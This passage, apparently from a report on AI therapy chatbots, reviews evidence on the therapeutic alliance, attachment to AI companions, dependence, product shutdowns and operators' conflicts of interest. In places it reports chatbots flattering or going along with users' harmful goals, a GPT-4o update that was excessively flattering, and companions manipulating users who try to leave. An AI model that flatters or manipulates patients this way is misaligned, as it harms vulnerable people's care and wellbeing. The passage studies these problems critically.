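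Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, gathered 60 samples, with 6,061 patients, from studies that had also measured a rival explanation. Some studies recorded patients' characteristics at intake, some recorded treatment processes, such as how competently therapists followed their method, and some recorded both. The correlations between alliance and outcome stayed between .23 and .31 with or without adjustment for these factors. So the link is not just a side effect of having patients who are easier to treat or therapists with better technique, at least as far as researchers have measured these, though factors that nobody recorded could still contribute to it.

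A second approach is to check whether a stronger alliance comes before milder symptoms or after them. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, obtained records of the first seven sessions from 17 studies in nine countries, with 5,350 patients. They tested whether, when a patient rated the alliance higher than usual in a session, her symptoms were milder than usual the following week. Comparing each patient with herself removes the effect of lasting differences between patients, such as how easily they get on with people.

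Flückiger and colleagues found effects in both directions. After a session in which a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above her own average, her symptoms at the next session were about 0.065 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for her previous symptoms. When she arrived with symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual, she rated the alliance about 0.15 standard deviations lower at the end of that session. The second effect is larger, but it was measured over about 50 minutes and the first usually over a week, so the two are hard to compare. They describe an upward spiral, in which a better alliance eases symptoms and milder symptoms improve the alliance. This pattern was weaker in patients with severe symptoms, who needed it more, and stronger in those whose alliance was good to begin with.

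These effects are small, though they could add up over a course of treatment. The same patients also rated both their therapist and their own symptoms, so a good mood on the day could make both ratings more favourable.

The third piece of evidence is an analysis of 152 studies by Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*. The strength of the link between alliance and outcome varied with the number of patients per therapist, even after the researchers allowed for who rated the alliance, the questionnaire and the study design. If the link came entirely from patients, it should not matter whether 100 patients shared five therapists or fifty. It seems that some therapists form better alliances than others across their caseloads, and that their patients benefit.

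None of these results comes from an experiment, but it is hard to explain all three unless the alliance does some good. If part of the alliance depends on what the therapist does, a software designer could in principle copy that part, but would first need to know what good therapists do to earn their scores.

### Ruptures

Therapists who form strong bonds with patients are not always agreeable. Flückiger and colleagues reproduce a conversation from the fifth session of a patient's CBT for generalized anxiety. The patient begins by calling the therapist the expert and saying he trusts him to show the way. The therapist thanks him but says they need a common understanding of how to go on. When the therapist then brings up the diary of thoughts and situations they had planned together, the patient calls it "damned silly stuff".

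The therapist asks whether the silly part was the diary or the thoughts in it, without dropping the diary or insisting on it. The patient starts to talk about the wild young man he was before he had a good job, a smart house and children, and admits he is afraid to look honestly at that younger self. After a pause, the therapist asks whether his wife is reading the diaries. The patient had thought of discussing them with her but isn't sure he should. A more obliging therapist would have accepted the compliment at the start, or excused him from the homework, and would have learned nothing about the fear that was getting in the way of the homework.

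In psychotherapy, a *rupture* is a temporary deterioration in the alliance, which may be a quarrel about goals, a patient's failure to cooperate with a task, or a strain in the bond. In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) explain that ruptures often follow when a therapist challenges a patient, and that a rupture they acknowledge and resolve together can bring new insight and strengthen the alliance. Unresolved ruptures may lead to worse outcomes. Ruptures are also easy to miss, because patients who see themselves as too friendly may rate their therapist highly and not mention what upset them. Flückiger and colleagues advise therapists to address a rupture directly and immediately.

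They also warn that agreement on goals does not oblige a therapist to accept whatever goal the patient brings. Suppose a dangerously underweight woman with anorexia wants to lose more weight and her therapist agrees to help. She could truthfully report on the questionnaire that they agree on goals and tasks and that he respects her. He would get an excellent score while doing her serious harm. Trained therapists hardly ever do this, so researchers can treat a high score as a good sign. But an AI caregiver that tends to please its users could get the same score by going along with them.

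### Trials of chatbots

The best-known trial of an AI therapist tested Dartmouth College's Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes it as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 American adults through ads on Meta's platforms for their *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). The participants had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

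*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) summarizes the results for Therabot. Among people who received it, depressive symptoms fell by 51%, anxiety by 31% and eating concerns by 19%, with effect sizes (d) between 0.82 and 0.85. On average, they sent 260 messages and used the program for just over six hours. They rated the alliance at about 3.6 out of 5, which Dartmouth called comparable to working with a mental health professional.

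These are large improvements for six hours of typing. But a waiting list controls only for the passage of time, not for the hope that comes with a new treatment or the effect of being asked how you are. Heinz and his colleagues had alliance scores for the people who used Therabot, but *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heinz's team did not examine whether people with better scores improved more.

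That gap is typical. Of the 14 CBT chatbot studies that Im and Woo reviewed, 12 reported nothing about the alliance. The only other study that reported on it found that Chinese students who used a CBT chatbot called XiaoE became less depressed, and reported a better alliance, than students who had an e-book or a general-purpose chatbot. But XiaoE both taught CBT and was better company than an e-book, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

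Schläpfer and colleagues ran the missing analysis on a simpler program, CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to people with cancer. Lumy, a chatbot that follows scripted rules, coaches users once a week. The designers wanted users to form a strong bond with Lumy, so it uses their nicknames, expresses empathy and celebrates their achievements. The app had reduced distress in a randomized trial. For this analysis, the researchers compared 117 users' answers about the alliance in week 4 with their distress in week 10, adjusting for initial distress, sex, age and expectations of the app. A negative correlation means that people with a better alliance were less distressed later.

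| Part of the alliance | Average score (1 to 5) | Correlation with later distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2.79 | −.20 | −.37 to −.01 |
| Goals | 3.46 | −.19 | −.37 to −.01 |
| Bond | 4.04 | −.10 | −.27 to .09 |
| All three | 3.43 | −.18 | −.35 to .00 |

Users liked Lumy much more than they believed in the exercises, but their belief in the exercises better predicted how they felt six weeks later. Their bond with Lumy showed no clear relation to distress. Schläpfer and colleagues cite earlier studies of online programs in which agreement on tasks also usually predicted outcomes best.

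These results do not rule out an effect of the bond. The three confidence intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could be equal. At least a quarter of the users gave Lumy the highest possible score for the bond, so the scale can't distinguish between them. The researchers also suggest that a bond may result from early improvement. They measured the alliance only once, in week 4, when some users may already have been feeling better. They excluded 160 other users who had not supplied enough data, perhaps including many who disliked the app. Most of those who remained were women, and the estimates for the 19 men are too imprecise to be useful.

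The overall correlation of −.18 is weaker than the .278 for human therapists, but the comparison is biased against the app. Part of the human figure comes from differences between good and bad therapists, whereas everyone in the CanRelax study used the same Lumy, so its correlation reflects only differences between users. If a chatbot is bad at forming alliances, that weakness affects everyone who uses it, not just the few dozen patients a therapist sees in a year.

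*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, October 2026) reports the most informative trial so far. Swedish adults with social anxiety took a nine-week online course, and 176 of the 263 participants received written comments on their homework about once a week. For half of the 176, a human wrote the comments, usually a psychology student in the last term of clinical training. For the other half, an OpenAI model drafted the comments and a psychologist checked them but never changed any. The researchers told half of each group the truth about who was writing and deceived the other half. Everyone had agreed beforehand that they might be misled.

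Before the course began, participants thought comments from a human would be more credible. During the course, the researchers detected no effect of either the actual writer or the believed writer on symptoms or the alliance. Afterward, they offered to tell participants who had written the comments, and only about a fifth wanted to know.

A null result is weak evidence when the trial is small, and this one stopped early with 263 people instead of the planned 480, or about 44 for each combination of writer and label. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI comments no worse than human ones if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points on a 68-point social anxiety scale. The confidence interval extended to 5.91 points, so they could not rule that out.

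Hlynsson and colleagues also tracked the alliance and symptoms through the course. A stronger alliance predicted a later fall in symptoms, but milder symptoms did not predict a stronger alliance later. This suggests more strongly that the alliance helps than the findings from face-to-face therapy, where the alliance and symptoms influence each other. However, the analysis was exploratory. It compared participants with one another rather than measuring change within each person, because the sample was too small for the stricter method. It also pooled participants who received human comments with those who received AI comments. The trial does show that a useful alliance can accompany very little contact. Participants received one letter a week about their homework, without late-night conversations or a character to become attached to.

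### Alliance and frequency of use

Outside trials, most of the evidence links the alliance to how much people use a chatbot, not to whether they get better. In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, people with higher alliance scores talked to chatbots about their mental health more often (the correlation was .36 among students and .26 among the general public). Higher scores also went with longer conversations among students, but not among the general public.

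The survey can't show whether a good alliance makes people return to the chatbot or whether using the chatbot strengthens the alliance. Even if the alliance does make them return, frequent use doesn't necessarily mean they are getting better, since a patient who is improving may write less. A company that earns more when people write more would welcome a high alliance score whether or not patients were improving.

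*Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for mental health, compared how writers felt about using AI with how strong their bond with it was and whether they and the AI seemed to agree on tasks and goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with how writers felt was .93 for agreement on tasks, .79 for agreement on goals, and only .12 for the bond. Many of the writers who described a strong bond but were unhappy also reported addiction or emotional dependence. Poor alliances were more common where people used the AI for companionship.

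The figures for tasks and goals are suspiciously high. Someone who writes that a chatbot was no help with her panic attacks expresses both a disagreement about tasks and a low opinion of the chatbot, so the two measures are nearly bound to match. The low figure for the bond is more interesting, because it means that people who felt close to an AI were not much more likely than others to be pleased with it.

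### Can a questionnaire for two people measure one?

All these chatbot scores come from questionnaires that psychologists wrote about the relationship between a patient and a therapist. Researchers usually adapt them by replacing "my therapist" with "the app" or the chatbot's name. In the CanRelax study, the statements about the bond referred to Lumy and those about goals and tasks referred to the app, so users were rating two different things.

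There is a reasonable case for continuing this approach. In *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies of AI and other digital tools and found versions of Bordin's three parts of the alliance in many of them. Some chatbots, for example, set goals with the user at the start. Chatbots' scores also look similar to those of human therapists. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* reports averages of 4.10, 4.10 and 4.04 out of 5 at weeks 4, 8 and 12 for a chatbot called Pat. Earlier studies had found 3.75 for Wysa, 3.36 for Woebot and about 3.8 for some human therapists.

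Defenders can also point out that the alliance with a human therapist is partly the patient's perception. Researchers mostly measure it by asking only the patient, and Flückiger and colleagues found that patients' ratings predict outcomes at least as well as therapists' ratings do. If a patient does her exercises because she feels that someone understands her, the exercises may work whether or not anyone does. An AI may even have an advantage over a human listener. *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, says that people may disclose more to a program because they know it cannot judge them.

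The first objection concerns the wording. "My therapist and I respect each other" describes two people, so it is unclear what a user is agreeing to when the other party is Lumy. *A bridge, not a destination* (2026), a study of YouTube viewers' opinions of AI support, raises the possibility that users project the relationship onto the system. Cadena and colleagues think that agreement between a user and a present-day chatbot is mostly "goal mirroring", in which the program repeats the user's aims back, and that the bond is only a feeling of being on the same side.

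Cadena and colleagues propose a different term, the *digital therapeutic nexus*, and divide it into levels. At the informational level, a system answers questions much as a search engine does. At the supportive level, it comforts people and makes suggestions but avoids confronting them. At the transformational level, it also uses what it knows of a person's history, challenges them when they need it, notices when they have taken offence, and renegotiates goals and tasks. They would use alliance questionnaires only for systems at this last level, which they think no current system has reached. They cite a 2024 comparison in which chatbots' written replies seemed more empathetic than those of human therapists, while the humans asked more questions and more often explored what patients were doing to make things worse. That comparison is now two years old and worth repeating with current models.

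A weak step in their argument is the claim that genuine agreement requires some earlier challenge or disagreement. If a patient tells her doctor that she would like to sleep through the night, and he immediately says that this is a sensible thing to work on, they have agreed. His agreement is worth having because he would have objected to a bad goal. The woman with anorexia needs a therapist who would refuse her, and the woman who sleeps badly is also better off with a doctor who would refuse a bad goal, even though she will never learn that he would.

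Researchers can find out whether a chatbot would object to a patient's bad goals by giving it such goals and watching what it does, which a patient questionnaire cannot show. Patients' ratings of their agreement with the chatbot are worth collecting if it resists dangerous goals and explains why, because its agreement with sensible ones is then informative. If it accepts everything, a high score shows only that people enjoy having their plans accepted. In the Belgian survey, 12 members of the public mentioned the chatbot's compliance as a reason for using it.

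Pat's three average scores over twelve weeks were nearly identical. In face-to-face CBT for panic disorder, by contrast, researchers who measured the alliance before and after each session found that it rose during sessions and slipped back between them. Pat's steady scores might mean that parents found Pat reliably helpful or, equally, that Pat never said anything a parent would mind. Averages can also stay level while individual users quarrel with Pat and make up, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot called Ash, notes that little is known about how an alliance with an AI develops in ordinary use.

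### How much closeness does the evidence support?

Operators can fairly cite some of this research in favour of a warmer product. Patients do better on average when the alliance is good, and the bond is part of the alliance. The bond probably also helps with the other parts, since people tolerate a challenge more easily from someone they trust. Cadena and colleagues worry that users might leave a chatbot that began to contradict them, and users would most easily leave one they had no bond with.

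But the correlation of .278 is for all three parts of the alliance together, and it comes from therapists who kept boundaries. Nearly all of them saw patients at fixed times and did not message them each morning to ask how they had slept. Within that range, patients with a somewhat stronger alliance did somewhat better. Hardly any patients in the studies had a therapist who was available all night, remembered every conversation and told them they had been missed. The studies therefore don't show that a companion that does these things would do even more good, since a benefit within the range studied may not continue beyond it.

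The results also suggest that developers would do most good by working on the tasks a chatbot offers, which appear to matter at least as much as the bond. It is fairly easy to raise a bond score by having a chatbot use people's nicknames and congratulate them, as Lumy did, and much harder to find an exercise that an exhausted patient with cancer will think worth doing. An operator could begin by having the AI caregiver ask what the patient wants to achieve, suggest one or two ways to do it, and ask again after a few weeks whether they still make sense to her. The operator should report scores for goals, tasks and bond separately, because a stronger bond alone can raise the average.

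For the woman with the transplanted kidney, a good alliance with DeepSeek would mean that they were both trying to keep the kidney working. She would take her tablets and go to Hangzhou with a list of questions, and the program would object when she proposed to halve her dose, even though she might feel a little less fond of it that evening.

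## What happens when patients become attached to an AI system, and when it changes or ends?

Attachment theory began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers. A frightened toddler runs to his mother, calms down, and goes back to exploring. Psychologists later described similar bonds between adults, and between people and their pets, favorite celebrities and treasured objects. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that people also form such bonds with AI companions. If that is right, a patient who misses a chatbot is behaving normally, and operators can foresee that changing or closing it will hurt people.

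### The four markers

Psychologists recognize attachment by four markers, and De Freitas finds some evidence for each. One is *proximity maintenance*, the wish to stay close to a particular figure. Of 14 Replika users interviewed, some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it every night before bed. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The Replika result describes only people who kept using the app, since those who felt nothing for it had presumably stopped before the survey.

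*Separation distress* is the grief and longing that follow an attachment figure's absence. When researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about various losses, the users expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favorite app, car or game character. A beloved pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than about losing the other products, which suggests that they were imagining something closer to bereavement than to a customer's annoyance.

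A *safe haven* is a figure a person turns to for comfort. In experiments by De Freitas and others, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. Over a week of use, it recurred each day but did not build up from one day to the next. In another study, people who texted daily with a randomly chosen human peer became less lonely than people who texted with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. Few lonely patients have a peer assigned to text them every day, so for many the realistic alternative to a chatbot is having no one to talk to.

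A *secure base* gives a person the confidence to do things without the attachment figure, as the toddler does when he returns to his toys. De Freitas considers the evidence for this marker the most tentative. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who did not have the app. But studies like this rarely compare the companion with any other source of support, so the benefit may not be specific to the companion. Other researchers have found signs that AI companions replace human company, but their strongest studies, one of which followed people for 12 months, had no comparison group without AI.

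*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on Reddit posts that a classifier had judged to concern teenagers. In these accounts, attachment to a chatbot could help users pursue other relationships or make it harder. One user found the courage to speak to a crush by practicing romantic conversations with a chatbot. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, while knowing that it wasn't real. Only the first user had a secure base, an attachment that gives a person the confidence to explore. A patient can likewise seek out an AI caregiver, miss it and find comfort in it, and still see fewer people and skip her appointments.

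### What makes the bond strong

De Freitas calls AI companions *hyper attachment* objects because they combine features that other attachment figures have only in part. For example, a dog is always there and never judges but can't discuss a diagnosis, while a husband can discuss it but needs sleep and sometimes disagrees with his wife. An AI companion answers at any hour, appears to understand, and nearly always approves of how the user feels. It can also seem to need looking after, which some companies exploit when users try to leave. De Freitas's comparison classifies attachment figures by their features, so it can't show how much each feature contributes to attachment.

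Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured some of the factors that contribute to attachment. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked to the AI only once.

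People who talked with a warm version of the AI felt sadder when conversations ended than people who talked with a cold one, by about 6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and felt more understood, by 10 points. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, and the warmest version put people off somewhat. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the level at which attachment peaked.

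Surprisingly, the model's memory barely increased participants' attachment, though they easily noticed whether it remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend when it did. This may be because a month of ten-minute conversations left little to remember. The young people in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample repeatedly reminded forgetful characters of their shared past, and copied old conversations into new accounts. Perhaps memory makes losing an old bond much more painful, even if it adds little to a new one.

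Attachment comes partly from the user. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who had AI companions, then had 110 of them chat weekly for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot. From the third week, these participants began to see Study Bot much as they saw their own companions. A psychoanalyst might call this transference. The researchers did not test people without companions, who might have stayed indifferent to Study Bot. Still, an operator that makes its chatbot plainer should expect some users to become attached to it.

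### Does the comfort last?

In the best-known trial of dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with free, personal or impersonal topics. Average loneliness fell very slightly, and so did time spent with other people. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better than not using one, and the time of year might explain both changes.

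In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. According to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers had registered questions in advance about voice and topic, which they assigned at random. Participants chose how long to talk, so a woman whose marriage broke up that month might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also become lonelier, without either causing the other.

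At equal amounts of use, people with the expressive voice were less dependent than people who typed. But they talked for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed, and longer use went with greater dependence. Encouraging longer use is one of the main ways an attractive voice could make people dependent, and Fang and colleagues removed its effect by adjusting for time. Their result therefore may not contradict Kirk and colleagues, who found that a warmer AI made people more attached.

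Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence about warmth, because the researchers assigned how warm each person's AI was. The warm versions lifted people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. By the end, they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably tiny. People who had discussed personal matters were slightly worse off emotionally than people who had discussed policy. Compared with people who talked to the AI once, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. This last comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to daily or single conversations.

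The warm versions also became less enjoyable. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. The researchers classed 23% of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people will fit that description by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the difference between randomized groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 where people also talked about personal matters.

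Both trials studied general adult users and general-purpose models. Therabot, which offered treatment to people with diagnosed or suspected disorders, reduced symptoms compared with a waiting list. So an operator can reasonably offer warmth to comfort patients and help them do the treatment, but it has little evidence for advertising warmth itself as good for their health.

### When does reliance become harmful?

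It is normal for a patient to rely on her nurse, so reliance on an AI caregiver needs some further feature to count as harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for that feature in how people rely on the AI. It defines overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that takes away a person's autonomy, and it assesses any resulting harm separately. The researchers applied a list of 14 behaviors and 35 harms to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the behaviors in 63.2% of the conversations and a harm in 10.5%.

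The 63.2% is a poor guide to how many people are in trouble. The researchers most often recorded users sharing their private lives, which every therapy patient does. They also counted feeling less alone, which most people would call a benefit. The more worrying behaviors were rare. Users said in five conversations that they did not need to talk to anyone else, and the researchers recorded compulsive returning only once. The list of harms included dependency and attachment, so it inevitably overlapped with the list of behaviors. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed overreliance, which suggests that an operator should look for a few people with a persistent pattern before worrying about every user who confides in a chatbot.

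Even the harms are open to interpretation. One woman said she was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had nobody else. The AI may have deepened her loneliness or only made her notice it, and noticing it could help if it led her to call a friend.

Namvarpour and colleagues judge dependence by what it displaces. They analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, including one by a user who talked to a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A third did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it because they were thinking about the chatbot during lessons. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so these accounts can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. They do show why counting hours isn't enough, since one person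 may give up sleep to talk for an hour a night while another gives up only an hour of television.

A test based on displacement has to allow for patients who have little to displace. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study became more distressed when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. If a housebound man talks to an AI caregiver all evening because nobody visits, the AI has not replaced anyone. It would start to harm him if a neighbor offered to visit and he refused. An operator could therefore ask regular users every few weeks what they have stopped doing since they started using the AI, and whether they would find it hard to stop using it.

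### Updates and closures

Therapists expect treatment to end, preferably because the patient no longer needs it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait of AI companions, along with the risk that the company will withdraw the product. The company therefore often decides when the relationship ends, regardless of how the user is doing.

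In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject", as *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) recounts. De Freitas and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after this change, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. After both changes, users wrote more negatively and longed for the old version. The reaction to Replika's change was stronger, with more sadness, signs of poor mental health and talk of having lost the companion altogether. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users grieve when a companion has changed so much that they no longer recognize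 it as the same one, which would explain how people could mourn a product that was still running.

Some of the people who protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away were attached to it, but many were not. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said they had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. Other users had built their work around the model and complained that OpenAI gave no notice.

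OpenAI soon gave GPT-4o back to paying customers. The Guardian reported that it retired the model on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that people attached to a model may fight its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to reverse an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If an operator has to correct an AI caregiver that agrees too readily with patients, the patients who most enjoyed the agreement may be the most resistant to the change.

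*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes and closures on 19 platforms. For 19 of these events, it analyzes about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. It uses forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for other events. When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds that a post expressed suicidal feelings rose by an estimated 11.5%, though the interval just included no change. If 1 post in 100 had expressed suicidal feelings before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would make it about 1.1 in 100. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when the change removed something the relationship depended on.

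These figures describe forums, and a forum can become gloomier because unhappy people post more, even if nobody feels worse. The researchers also mostly chose changes that had already caused complaints. Their comparison between events is more useful to an operator. Loneliness rose more where the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old version for a while. The estimated difference in odds was 49%, but the data fit anything from 7% to about 108%. The researchers found no clear immediate benefit from giving notice of a change, although expressions of depression grew more over the following two weeks where companies had explained the change badly. They also cite an experiment in which warning people that an AI conversation was about to end for good reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those more attached.

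### What clinicians owe at the end

Clinicians have rules for ending care because their patients may be attached to them and still need care. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. Before stopping, they normally discuss this with the patient and suggest other providers. They must also plan for interruptions, including their own illness or death. American doctors who withdraw from a case must usually give the patient enough time to find another doctor, commonly about 30 days. A doctor who drops a patient in need of care without allowing this time may be liable for *abandonment*.

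| Ending | Notice | Help with the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play, 2023 | None | None |
| The companion app Soulmate closes, 2023 | About a week | None |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | None, according to users | OpenAI later restored GPT-4o for paying users |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | Two weeks | Users could try to recreate companions on other models |
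| Woebot closes, June 2025 | About two months | Users could download their conversations |
| A doctor withdraws from a case | Often about 30 days | Referral, records and urgent care in the meantime |

Woebot's closure comes closest to the clinical standard. *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (HLTH, 2025) reports that the company e-mailed users in April that it would retire the app on 30 June, and promised to anonymize their data after 31 July. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulators' requirements. Two months is longer than many doctors give, but a therapist would also have asked each patient how she was taking the news and where she would go next. A mass e-mail can't do that, and the people who most need an answer may not open it.

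Users of the companion app Soulmate had a week's notice before it shut down. Scientific American describes a user named Mike, who lost his companion, Anne, when the app closed and told a researcher, "I hope she can come back". The notice gave people time to say goodbye, which has some value. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end, even though it took extra time. Few of them felt worse for doing so, but about 16% of those who had the coldest version did.

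### What an operator would owe

Clinicians don't have to provide care forever, but they have duties when they end it because they have let someone depend on them. The operator of an AI caregiver has done the same, often deliberately. It can fairly refuse to provide care forever because it sold software and never took anyone on as a patient, but it still has duties when the service ends. How much it owes should depend on how much reliance it invited. A company that sells a nightly companion to people with depression owes more than one whose general assistant some patients happen to confide in.

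Before an update, the operator should find out whether the change will alter anything users recognize or rely on, such as the chatbot's tone of voice or its memory of a dead husband's name. It can test the new version with long-standing users who agree to try it, tell all users what will change and when, and run both versions side by side for a few weeks. But if the chatbot has a dangerous fault, such as encouraging patients to stop taking their tablets, the operator should correct it the same day, just as a psychologist should not continue a harmful treatment because the patient likes it. The operator should still give patients an explanation and a way to reach a person. Where the danger is less immediate, it can reduce use gradually, as Character.AI did when it limited users under 18 to two hours a day before ending their open-ended chats.

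The 30 days' notice that doctors often give is a sensible minimum before a shutdown, and people who use the AI for serious illness may need longer. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) argue for clear endings that direct people toward human relationships. One of their designs is a companion with a limited life that users know about from the start. The AI caregiver could use its last weeks to help a patient write a summary for her doctor and decide whom to call on a bad night. It should not tell her that it is afraid to die. Providing this notice period costs money, and the company may have none left. The maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round collapsed. Just as therapists plan for their own deaths while they are well, operators should set aside enough money for the notice period while they are solvent.

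A lapsed subscription may feel the same to a user as a shutdown, though it is a smaller event for the company. One young person in Namvarpour and colleagues' study kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Clinicians may stop treating people who don't pay, but they should raise the problem early. Psychologists may not withhold records over an unpaid bill when a patient needs them for emergency treatment. An operator could follow the same rules by warning users well before access ends and letting them read and export old conversations afterward. If someone's card fails while she is writing about suicide, the operator should let the conversation continue until she has reached help, and deal with the bill later.

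## When does an AI caregiver serve interests other than the patient's?

When a suicidal woman's payment card is declined, the operator of her AI caregiver has to choose between its roles as her care provider and as the seller of her subscription. Clinicians would call this a dual relationship and ask whether the second role could foreseeably harm her. We should ask that question about the operator, because it writes the chatbot's instructions and collects the money, while the chatbot has no business of its own or private life that could interfere with her care.

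### The operator's other roles

| Operator's other role | What it gains | How this could distort the care | Can the patient see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of subscriptions | Another fee each month she stays | The chatbot discourages her from leaving after she has recovered | She sees the price, but may not notice efforts to keep her |
| Seller of products | Sales or commission | It recommends a supplement she doesn't need | Rarely, if the recommendation comes up in conversation |
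| Carrier of advertising | Payment for her attention | It draws out conversations | She sees the ad, but not its influence on the conversation |
| Data collector | Material for training, new products and marketing | It asks for more than her care requires | Only if she reads the privacy policy |
| Insurer | Lower spending on claims | It suggests waiting when she needs a specialist | She may know who runs it, but not its instructions |
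| Employer | Fewer days of sick leave | It urges her back to work too soon | She may know who runs it, but not who reads her answers |

An operator's own interests often match the patient's. An insurer saves money if its chatbot reminds a man to take his tablets and he stays out of hospital. It may also save money if the chatbot persuades him that he doesn't need to see a surgeon about his knee. Both messages could sound friendly and plausible, and he couldn't tell from the conversation which one was for his benefit.

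### Paid to keep the patient

Suppose a man pays $15 a month for a chatbot that helps him with panic attacks. The operator earns $45 if he recovers and cancels after three months, and $360 if he keeps paying for two years. A therapist also loses a fee when a patient recovers, but one with a waiting list fills the empty hour the following week. A chatbot can talk to everyone who signs up, so its operator has no waiting list from which to replace a customer who leaves.

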